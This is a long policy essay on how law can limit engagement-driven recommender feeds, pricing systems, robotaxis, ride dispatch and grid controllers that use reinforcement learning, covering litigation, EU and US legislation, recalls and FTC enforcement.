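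Judge Kuhl refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. She also denied the companies a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube did so on 13 July. The companies will make their arguments in later filings. One of YouTube's main arguments at trial was that it is not a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

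### When an illness has many causes

After the verdict, Meta called teenage mental health "profoundly complex" and said no one could link it to a single app. Goldman notes that Kaley had suffered a great deal of trauma, which the companies blamed for her illness. He adds that some evidence suggested social media had helped her cope. He expects most other plaintiffs to have similar histories.

Statistics alone can't resolve such a case. Suppose 10 in every 100 teenagers would become depressed without seeing long runs of distressing videos, and 12 do after seeing them. If the runs caused two extra illnesses and prevented none, the chance that they caused any particular teenager's illness is 2/12, or about 17%. If a court had only these figures and required proof that the feed more likely than not caused the illness, it would reject all 12 claims, and the firm would pay nothing for the two illnesses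 it caused. If the court accepted all 12, the firm would pay for six times as many illnesses as it caused. Paying each teenager a sixth of their losses would produce the right total, but courts seldom divide damages this way.

Courts can, however, look at evidence about the individual. Her viewing history might show whether the run of videos began before or after her symptoms, and her doctor might know what else was happening in her life. The law also doesn't require a single cause. Kaley's jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor, so it could accept that trauma had harmed her too. Trauma may also have made her more vulnerable to the platforms. This approach is reasonable, but it leaves a jury plenty of room to guess, particularly while scientists disagree about how much feeds affect their users.

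### Design, content and free speech

Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, thinks a platform's design can't be separated from its content. He imagines an Instagram on which every post is a video of paint drying. It would have the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but nobody would become addicted. He concludes that the harm comes from what people post, which Section 230 covers. If plaintiffs can relabel every decision about presenting posts as "design", the law gives little protection, even to a small forum that sorts its posts by date. Goldman also considers the distinction between design and content illusory, and regards configuring a feed as a publisher's editorial decision.

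The thought experiment shows that content is necessary for the harm, not that it is sufficient. One feed could spread 300 sad videos across 300 teenagers, while another sends the same 300 to one girl. The difference between her experience and theirs comes entirely from the software. Even so, her claim depends on what the videos were about, while a complaint about autoplay mostly does not. Section 230 is therefore a greater threat to claims about recommendation algorithms than to claims about the other features, and an appeal court could reject the algorithm claims but allow the rest.

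The companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects their choice of what to show as editorial expression, as they do against laws that regulate feeds directly. That argument is awkward for a firm that also claims nobody there chose the sequence. Goldman warns that redesigning the platforms would affect many people who benefit from them and had no voice in the trial. A court could reduce that effect by focusing on warnings or on a limit that users can switch off.

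### Whether damages change the design

The $6 million "will barely register" on the companies' balance sheets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026). But Common Dreams describes Kaley as the first of nearly 2,500 plaintiffs in the consolidated case. If they all won as much as she did, the total would be about $15 billion. That is unlikely, but Goldman thinks the industry's liability could reach many tens of billions once new plaintiffs come forward. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case that state prosecutors brought on a different legal theory.

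Damages deter a firm only if it expects to pay for most of the harm it causes. In the earlier example, the feed did $5 million of harm a year, and a limit on repetition costing $2 million would have prevented it. If only one in 20 victims sues and wins, the firm expects to pay $250,000, so it saves money by leaving the feed unchanged. Punitive damages can make up the difference, but in this example a court would have to award each successful plaintiff 20 times her losses, whereas Kaley's jury awarded twice hers.

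Compensation also comes late. Kaley was a child when her problems began and 20 when she won. Supporters of liability reply that firms respond to the lawsuits they expect as well as those they have lost. Scientific American's *Jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent in landmark social media addiction case* compares the trial with the tobacco lawsuits of the 1990s, which led to restrictions on marketing to young people decades after researchers had linked smoking to cancer.

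Liability can also discourage firms from finding out what their systems do. One of Kaley's lawyers said that internal documents proved the companies had chosen profits over children. A lawyer for another platform might conclude that the platform should stop studying harm to teenagers, or at least stop writing down the results. Strict liability weakens this incentive, since ignorance is no defence and the firm saves money by preventing injuries. The EU's penalty for withholding evidence also helps, but a court cannot order a firm to disclose the results of an experiment it never ran. Someone would have to require the experiment before anyone was hurt, and a regulator might do so through the Digital Services Act's risk assessments.

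## The case for limiting what a system may pursue

Audits, change plans and lawsuits leave a firm free to decide what its system pursues, as long as it manages the risks or pays for the damage. Some campaigners and lawmakers think certain rewards, inputs and features should be banned because no assessment could make them safe.

Suppose a feed's reward is the number of minutes teenagers watch, and a regulator makes the firm limit runs of sad videos. The system will keep searching for other ways to hold their attention, perhaps with cliffhangers or feuds between influencers, and the regulator can act against each new method only after discovering it. If the law removes watch time from the reward, the system is no longer rewarded for finding these methods. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) make a similar point about companies in *Digital Fairness Act*, arguing that manipulative and addictive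 designs "predictably stem from the incentives of engagement-driven business models".

A ban can also be much easier to enforce. The European Commission needed years to reach preliminary findings on TikTok's rabbit holes, but an inspector can check within a minute whether the next video starts by itself. But a ban also stops harmless uses, so it makes most sense where those uses have little value. Without autoplay, an adult has to tap once per video, whereas a teenager with a rare illness who loses personalisation might no longer see the only videos by other people who have it.

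### Limits on the reward

Few laws restrict the reward itself. China's rules on recommendation algorithms come closest. Since March 2022, they have banned companies from setting up models that induce users to become addicted or spend too much. But they don't prohibit any specific reward, so a company could keep maximising watch time and argue that its users aren't addicted. In Europe, a parliamentary committee called for a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Parliamentary committee pushes for tougher rules* (2025).

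The EU's AI Act restricts effects instead. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation to distort behaviour harmfully. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

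Both bans apply even if the distortion is only an effect of the system and not its objective. That suits RL, where a system can learn to exploit people without anyone at the firm intending it. But the bans would still be hard to enforce in the case of the 15-year-old whose feed showed her 300 videos about sadness and despair. Her age counts as a vulnerability, and her depression is probably a significant harm. A regulator would still have to show that the feed exploited her age and distorted her behaviour, and the company would say the feed was responding to her interests. Article 5 is written as a prohibition, but enforcing it requires much of the evidence that a lawsuit would.

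In *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed that governments stop developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan over long horizons, because safety tests on such agents could not be trusted.

### Limits on the state

Lawmakers have been more willing to restrict what data a system may use about its users than what it may pursue. Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated evaluation of people from their personal data. The profiled version can remain the default, so the rule helps only people who find the alternative and stay with it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Facebook and Instagram users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one.

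New York and California instead make the unprofiled feed the default for minors. Under laws both states passed in 2024, a platform needs a parent's consent before it shows anyone under 18 an "addictive feed", roughly one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or the user's device. Without consent, it may still show a chronological feed of posts from accounts the minor follows. New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the rules she proposed in September 2025. California's law covers users a platform knows to be minors and requires age checks from January 2027.

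The Commission's KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, would restrict the use of behavioural data throughout the EU. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* that Article 10 would make recommenders give "primary weight" to what minors say they want to see. Recommendations based on implicit behavioural signals, such as watch time, would be off by default. Platforms also could not use personal data from outside the service or recommend content to minors that becomes risky through repetition.

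Limiting the state would do a lot to prevent rabbit holes, since a system with no record that the girl lingered on sad videos can't single her out for more. It would do less to reduce sensational content, because if the reward is still minutes watched, the system can show everybody whatever holds the average viewer longest.

### Limits on actions

Autoplay and infinite scroll are easier to identify than a reward or a profile. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes Article 9 of the KIDS Act, which would forbid social media and video platforms to use designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. The article lists autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications meant to bring minors back, rewards for posting, and features that take away a benefit if users don't return regularly.

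For adults, the Commission proposed a weaker rule on 11 November 2026. Its Digital Fairness Act would require services to let people switch off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that can reasonably be foreseen to do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The two bills are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text, according to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*.

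Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises the off switch in Article 17 of the later bill. The Commission considered disabling these features by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Of the people who told its public consultation that they wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in to the features. This weakens the argument from consumer experience, although the respondents aren't a representative sample. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that annoy people until somebody proposes to weaken the law.

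EDRi's position paper *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) calls for the law to presume that addictive design is unfair if it removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling. Under its proposals, features that encourage people to spend time or money would also be off until users turn them on.

Whether autoplay is on by default probably matters more than whether users can turn it off. If adults turned it off as rarely as TikTok's EU users set up keyword filters (at most about 6% did), nearly everyone would keep it, including many of the people who find it hardest to stop watching. An off switch could also give companies a defence. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that some of the features may already be unlawful as manipulative design or unfair commercial practices, and wants the law to make clear that offering a switch doesn't excuse them.

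### Limits by age and vulnerability

The KIDS Act would also bar children under 13 from having an account. Parents could set up limited accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, with no more than an hour's use a day, and teenagers could open their own from 15. Dreyer (2026), in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, notes that the age limits don't cover people who watch without an account, as they can on YouTube, but the design rules do. The bill doesn't cover messaging services, even though much of the risk to minors from strangers arises there.

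To treat children differently, a platform has to know which users are children. It would have to close existing accounts if it could not establish the holder's age, and apply the design rules to every user it had not shown to be an adult. Schmon (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that such checks would undermine everyone's privacy. They may also work poorly. According to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, Australia's online safety regulator found in August that teenagers were getting around that country's account ban fairly easily. Switching off autoplay for everybody would avoid the checks and only slightly inconvenience adults.

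The Digital Fairness Act would extend this approach to prices. Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that traders would not have to process extra data to find out whether a customer is either. This is a particular problem with learning systems. A pricing system might learn to charge more for hotel rooms booked at 3 am because those customers accept higher prices, without anybody at the firm knowing that many of them are leaving home in an emergency. The firm could say it lacked the required knowledge. Banning the use of the booking hour, or banning the software itself, as New York and California have done with some shared pricing software, would avoid that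 argument.

The main limits stood as follows in December 2026:

| Law or proposal | Part of the system it limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China's recommendation rules | Reward, if it induces addiction | In force since 2022 |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Any part, if the effect is harmful manipulation | In force since February 2025 |
| DSA, Article 38 | State, if the user chooses | In force |
| New York's feed law | State, for minors without parental consent | Passed in 2024; starts 180 days after final rules |
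| California's feed law | State, for minors without parental consent | Passed in 2024; largely survived an industry appeal in 2025 |
| KIDS Act | State and actions, for minors | Proposed; Parliament and Council must agree |
| Digital Fairness Act | Actions, if the user chooses; some personalised prices | Proposed; would apply 12 months after entry into force |

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

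The Commission is already seeking some of these limits through the DSA's duties to assess and reduce risks. On 6 February 2026 it announced its preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender breached the law. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission also said that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that the parental controls required time and skill from parents.

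The Commission said TikTok needed to change its service's basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, adapting its recommender, and introducing effective breaks, including at night. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*.

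On 10 July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook, covering the same four kinds of feature (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026)). It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real screen-time breaks and make the recommender "less engagement-oriented". The investigation began in May 2024, and Meta can defend itself before the Commission decides whether to fine it (PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine* (2026)).

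Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta case contestable and sees the announcement as largely strategic and symbolic. The articles on systemic risk don't prohibit infinite scroll, so a company can offer a different remedy and make the Commission show why that remedy isn't enough. The demand about the recommender is even vaguer, because it doesn't specify how much less engagement-oriented Meta's system should be or how to measure this. The two bills would give the Commission a firmer legal basis for its demands about features. For adults, though, the Digital Fairness Act would require only an off switch, which is less than the Commission has asked of Meta.

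### Would firms find a close substitute?

If the law bans a firm from rewarding its system for minutes of use, the firm has to reward something else, and the substitute may lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a calm feed gets teenagers to open the app four times a day for ten minutes each time, or 40 minutes in total, while a compulsive feed gets them to open it 12 times for eight minutes, or 96 minutes. A system that maximises minutes will choose the compulsive feed, and so will one that maximises visits. But if teenagers rate the calm feed 7 out of 10 and the compulsive one 5, a system rewarded for those ratings would choose the calm feed.

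In 2018 Facebook voluntarily changed what its system rewarded, giving more weight to "meaningful social interactions" such as comments and less to passive viewing. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents in which Facebook researchers warned that publishers and political parties had responded by posting more content that provoked outrage. A new reward can change what users see and still leave them worse off, partly because the people who post adapt to it.

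The KIDS Act deals with this problem by naming minors' stated preferences as the substitute, but its wording leaves some room for engagement to return. Suppose a teenager turns behavioural signals back on, and the platform gives stated preferences a weight of 0.6 and predicted engagement a weight of 0.4. One video scores 0.55 on preferences and 0.1 on engagement, for a total of 0.33 + 0.04 = 0.37. Another scores 0.45 and 0.9, for a total of 0.27 + 0.36 = 0.63. The second video ranks higher even though the teenager prefers the first, because engagement scores vary much more than preference scores. A regulator would need to check both the weights and how often each signal changes the order of the videos.

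Article 29 of the Digital Fairness Act would prohibit conduct that undermines compliance with the Act's new digital rules (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). That should stop a company from replacing autoplay with a nearly identical feature under another name. It is less clear that the article would cover a system that loses autoplay and learns by itself to send more tempting notifications. Lawmakers can write a broader ban, such as the one on any design "likely" to encourage compulsive use, but regulators would then have to argue about evidence again. Combining the two approaches seems better than using either alone, with a short list of banned features for quick enforcement and a general ban for new practices that firms and their systems develop.

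### Does a chronological feed serve users better?

Many of these laws allow a chronological feed, which shows posts in order of time. In the best-known experiment on such feeds, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to one for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms than those who kept the normal feed. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant change in political polarisation. The chronological feed therefore reduced use, but it didn't clearly give users better information.

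The participants were adults, and the study was about politics, so it provides little evidence about a depressed 15-year-old. A chronological feed also favors accounts that post constantly, and it suits some apps better than others. Instagram users can read their friends' posts in order, but TikTok mostly shows videos by strangers, so a feed limited to followed accounts would be a very different product.

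Ranking by users' stated preferences may be better than ranking by engagement. In a 2025 study of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues, the engagement-based algorithm amplified emotionally charged and hostile political tweets compared with a chronological feed, and users didn't prefer the political tweets it chose. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced the angry content but may have shown people more from their own political side. These results support restricting engagement signals more than they support banning ranking.

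### Free speech in the United States

American feed laws must also satisfy the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. It returned both cases to the lower courts, but the majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks other people's posts according to its own content standards. The majority did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that simply shows people what it predicts they will like.

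An RL feed trained only on minutes watched would fall into this gap, because it is hard to say what message its sequence of videos expresses. Platforms can answer that their engineers chose the reward and that real feeds also follow content rules. TikTok, for example, limits runs of sensitive videos, so its For You feed doesn't respond solely to user behaviour.

In September 2025, a federal appeals court ruled on a challenge to California's feed law by NetChoice, an industry group. The court refused to block the restriction on personalised feeds, because whether a feed is expressive depends on facts about that feed, and NetChoice had not shown that the restriction was unconstitutional in enough cases. Individual companies can still contest how the law applies to them. The court did block a requirement to hide the number of likes by default on minors' accounts, which it treated as a restriction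 on the content of speech.

The form of a limit therefore affects whether it would survive a legal challenge. A rule against showing ten dieting videos in a row depends on what the videos are about, so American courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. A ban on autoplay or behavioural profiles applies whatever the subject, so it has a better chance of being upheld. The EU has a separate reason to prefer rules on design. Dreyer explains that judging media content has traditionally been a matter for the member states, while design rules can rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market.

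Companies might also respond to *Moody* by adding content standards to a feed still ranked largely by engagement, and then claim protection for the whole feed. A court could test that claim by asking the company to rank the same videos with and without the standards. If the order hardly changes, the company's editorial judgement has little effect on what users see.

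## The case for relying on existing law and sector regulators

Lawmakers who ban a reward function, a kind of data or a feature have to decide in advance which part of a system is dangerous. Some officials and business groups would rather the law forbid harmful results, however a firm produces them, and leave enforcement to the agencies that already oversee cars, electricity and workplaces.

If three delivery companies each cut couriers' pay in one district by 10%, the couriers lose the same amount whether the company used RL, a prediction model retrained every night, or a manager with a spreadsheet. A law about RL would apply only to the first company, which could escape it by switching to nightly retraining. A law about unfair pay cuts would apply to all three. Gilbert and colleagues want special rules for RL, but their idea of "human-driven RL" supports this argument, since it implies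 that engineers can produce the same effects by hand.

Judge Frank Easterbrook made a similar argument about the internet in 1996. He said courts handle horse sales and injuries from horse kicks through ordinary contract and injury law, so nobody needs a separate "law of the horse".

Sector regulators also know their fields. A car regulator understands stopping distances and an electricity regulator understands how blackouts spread, while a new AI agency would have to learn both. A new layer of approval would delay systems that help people. If a better braking controller would prevent 200 injuries a year and a new licence took 18 months, the delay would allow 300 injuries that the controller would have prevented. The licence would be justified only if it prevented more harm than that by keeping bad controllers off the road.

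The Trump administration holds a version of this view. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress not to create a federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely instead on industry standards and "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise". It would also stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for "activity that would be lawful if performed without AI".

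A law can target effects without waiting for them to happen. A braking standard, for example, sets a required result, and a car has to meet it before anyone drives it. The technique can still matter, because test results go out of date faster for a decision rule that changes every night than for a spreadsheet revised once a year. A law could account for this without mentioning RL by requiring more frequent tests of rules that change more often.

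### Cars and recalls by software update

American car makers don't need a regulator's approval before they sell a car. They certify that it meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act if the car turns out to have a safety defect. A manufacturer that finds such a defect must report it within five working days, notify owners and provide a free remedy, which can be a wireless software update. The recall process is the same whether the defect is in a mechanical part or a learned decision rule.

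Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two recalls in November 2026, one for cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and one for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the company's entire driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that gives 3,871. It adds that Waymo had already sent out an update for the hand signals but was still developing one for the closed lanes.

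A recall doesn't make a car safer until there is a remedy, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways a few days earlier. Three Waymo cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury in connection with the closed lanes. Supporters of existing law can fairly count this as a success, because two vehicle regulators dealt with a dangerous behaviour using powers they already had, and neither needed to prove which algorithm was responsible.

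An earlier recall is less encouraging. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, and the company said it had fully deployed a software fix by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency found that most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025.

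The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the cars may have driven much further afterwards. Suppose there were 20 incidents in 10 million miles before the fix and 30 in 60 million miles after it. The rate would have fallen from 2 per million miles to 0.5, even though most of the incidents came after the fix. NHTSA would learn more from the number of stopped school buses the cars met and the share they passed. Even a much lower share might be unacceptable, since passing a stopped school bus is illegal and can kill a child.

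When a system learns its behaviour, later training can bring back a fault that an earlier update removed. This is much less likely with a mechanical repair, such as replacing a faulty bolt. A regulator would therefore want the company to repeat the school-bus test on every new version, which would resemble the change plans that regulators accept for medical devices.

It is not publicly known how much RL contributes to the driving of Waymo's commercial fleet. In 2022 Yiren Lu and colleagues at the company trained an experimental driving rule on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving data. Adding RL to imitation of human drivers reduced failures in the hardest test scenarios by over 38%. But nobody has publicly linked RL to the closed lanes, the hand signals or the school buses, and there is no known evidence that individual cars keep learning on the road.

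### Ride dispatch under the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 regulates companies that organise work through apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Its rules on automated management apply to systems that take or support decisions that significantly affect workers, including who gets an assignment and what it pays. Most of these rules protect self-employed drivers as well as employees.

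A platform must tell its drivers what data such a system uses, its main parameters and their relative importance, and how a driver's behaviour affects its decisions. It may not process data about a driver's emotional state or private conversations. Drivers can ask the platform to explain or review a decision, and it must answer a request for review within two weeks. Only a person may suspend or close a driver's account. At least every two years, the platform must involve drivers' representatives in evaluating how the system's decisions affect drivers. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of drivers' rights, it must take steps that can include changing the system or switching it off.

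A European ride-hailing company that scored trips the way Lyft does would have to disclose both parameters, the fare and the driver's expected earnings at the destination. It would also have to inform drivers before making changes that affect their working conditions, but presumably wouldn't have to announce each update to the earnings estimates, which change every few seconds.

Suppose the system also learns that drivers who accept cheap trips tend to keep accepting them, and starts sending them more of these trips. One of these drivers loses an average of €8 a week. If she asks why she didn't get a particular airport trip, the company can truthfully answer that another driver was closer. She could ask about a hundred trips and get a reasonable answer each time without discovering the pattern. The evaluation might reveal it, but only if the company compares the earnings of drivers who accept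 different kinds of trip. She would also lose €832 over two years.

The directive also forbids platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. But this rule covers only people in an employment relationship, so a genuinely self-employed driver could not rely on it.

The directive supports the idea that a labour regulator can write better rules for dispatch than a general AI agency could. It also weakens the claim that existing law was enough, because EU lawmakers had to write new rules for automated management. Those rules also depend on whether a company uses automation, so the company with the spreadsheet could escape some of them.

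### Electricity

There is no confirmed public case of RL running a transmission grid without human supervision. Gilbert and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it could "in theory" make power distribution more efficient. In the closest documented example, Ruisheng Diao and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had installed RL software in the control centre of the power company in China's Jiangsu province, where it exchanged data with the grid's management system every five minutes. They trained it to keep voltages within limits and reduce transmission losses. Their results came from tests on snapshots of the real grid, so they don't show that the software operated equipment by itself.

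Jerry Luo and colleagues at Google and DeepMind used RL to run grid-powered cooling systems at two commercial sites. In these live experiments, RL cut the systems' energy use by about 9% and 13%.

In the United States, an RL system that ran part of the high-voltage grid would have to meet the same standards as any other control method. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes these standards, and they become mandatory once a federal regulator approves them. One requires operators to balance supply and demand, and does not allow the imbalance to exceed a set limit for more than 30 minutes in a row. Another requires them to assess the state of the grid at least every half hour. Certified people must staff the control room. An operator that let the imbalance stay over the limit for 40 minutes would break the balancing rule whether an RL system or a tired employee was responsible.

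Continual learning fits less easily with the security standards. Operators of important control systems must keep a record of the installed software and authorise any change to it. For the most critical systems, they must also test changes before using them. If an update to a learned rule counts as a software change, a controller that updated itself every five minutes would need 288 authorisations a day. If it doesn't count, the controller could change its behaviour completely while the official record stayed the same. A utility would probably avoid the question by using a system whose learned rule is fixed before deployment.

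These standards protect the bulk power system and generally don't apply to household devices. If 500,000 homes had thermostats that learned to wait for cheap electricity, and each home started drawing 3 more kilowatts when the price dropped, demand would rise by 1,500 megawatts within minutes, more than the output of most nuclear reactors. Existing law would make the grid operator responsible for handling the surge, even though it has less control over the cause than the thermostat company, which designed the reward.

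### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest existing power over systems that no sector regulator covers. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices in most industries. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The test doesn't depend on the technology, so it could apply to a feed, a pricing system or a manager using a spreadsheet.

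The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows what the commission can do. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters in hundreds of stores. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and did not regularly monitor it afterwards. A settlement announced in December 2023 barred the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

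The commission had ordered companies to delete algorithms before. The law firm Mintz (2024) lists settlements with the photo app company Everalbum, the weight-loss company WW and the education company Edmodo. After the Everalbum case, the company Paravision confirmed that it had deleted the work in question.

Deletion works best when the problem is data that a company should never have collected. It would do less to fix a badly chosen reward. If a feed had learned to show teenagers long runs of sad videos, and the company deleted the decision rule but kept the viewing records and the reward, retraining could produce much the same feed. An effective order would have to make the company change the reward or the state the system uses to make decisions, or limit what the system may do. It would also have to cover later versions trained from the deleted one. Even then, users might keep the habits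 they had formed.

The current commission is using its powers more narrowly. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of the "more extreme measures", though he kept it as an option (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He described the commission's work as "law enforcement, which is very different from ex-ante regulations". The commission now concentrates on companies that lie about what their AI products can do (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).

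In December 2025 the Federal Trade Commission set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. It relied on an earlier dissent by Andrew Ferguson, now the chair, who had written that banning such a tool because somebody might misuse it was "inconsistent with our precedents and common sense". That is a reasonable objection to blaming a toolmaker for its customers' fraud, but it applies less well to a company that runs its own feed, because the company chooses the reward and harm can occur without customer misuse.

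A policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 could bring the commission closer to regulating rewards. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply the ban on deception to companies that market AI systems. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), a company might break the law by steering a system towards an objective that users did not request and would not expect. The commission is mainly concerned with ideological bias, but the same reasoning might apply to a chat assistant whose maker advertises it as giving the best possible answer while secretly rewarding it for keeping people talking. The maker could avoid liability by prominently disclosing the reward, and might then keep using it.

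### Federal override and Colorado's law

The same proposal is part of a dispute over whether American states may write their own AI laws. Supporters of existing law do not want fifty sets of new rules, and the White House wants Congress to override state laws that impose undue burdens. The White House framework would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

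Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill, and Republicans tried again to block enforcement that November (Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband money. An executive order alone can't cancel a state law. In its proposal, the FTC instead argues that a state law has no force where it would require a company to deceive consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

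The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI. A social media company that builds its own feed is both a developer and a user of AI, so the bill's effect on state audit rules for feeds could depend on how courts separate the two roles. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that are more protective than the bill. None of these efforts had become law by the end of that month.

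Colorado's AI Act has been the main target. The state passed it in 2024 to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and industry criticized it heavily. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case. The legislature replaced the Act with a narrower law before any court had ruled and before the Act had taken effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027.

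Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the measure covers software whose output materially influences an important decision about a person, in fields such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and healthcare. Companies must give notice that they use such software. If the result is unfavourable, they must describe the decision and the software's role in it. People can then correct false personal data, but not a prediction or a score. In RL terms, a rejected borrower could correct part of the state but not challenge the value the system had learned to attach to it.

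Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* adds that people can request human review where it is commercially reasonable, and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. Civil liberties advocates complain that the replacement dropped important testing requirements, while businesses still consider it too demanding. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks for at least a year between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general's office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which might exclude cases where a system learned to discriminate without anyone's knowledge.

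### Harms that belong to no regulator

Colorado's new law and vehicle recalls both start from something a person can point to, such as a rejected loan or a car in a closed lane. But RL can also cause harm through thousands of small decisions, each lawful and reasonable.

In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi company rewards its dispatch system for revenue, and the system gradually learns to keep cars away from a poor suburb, where trips are short. Over two years, the average wait there rises from 6 minutes to 20. Meanwhile, the city has cut the suburb's evening buses because many passengers had switched to robotaxis, and some residents can no longer get to night jobs. The cars have no safety defect, so a recall wouldn't help. There are no drivers for a labour inspector to protect. The company never promised a short wait, so it hasn't deceived anybody. A transport or civil rights agency might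 have the power to act, but it would first have to notice the trend and connect it with the dispatch system.

Gilbert and colleagues would object that all these agencies act too late, since none of them examines the reward before launch. In this case, someone who read the reward could have predicted that the system would neglect short trips, though probably not that the city would cut the buses.

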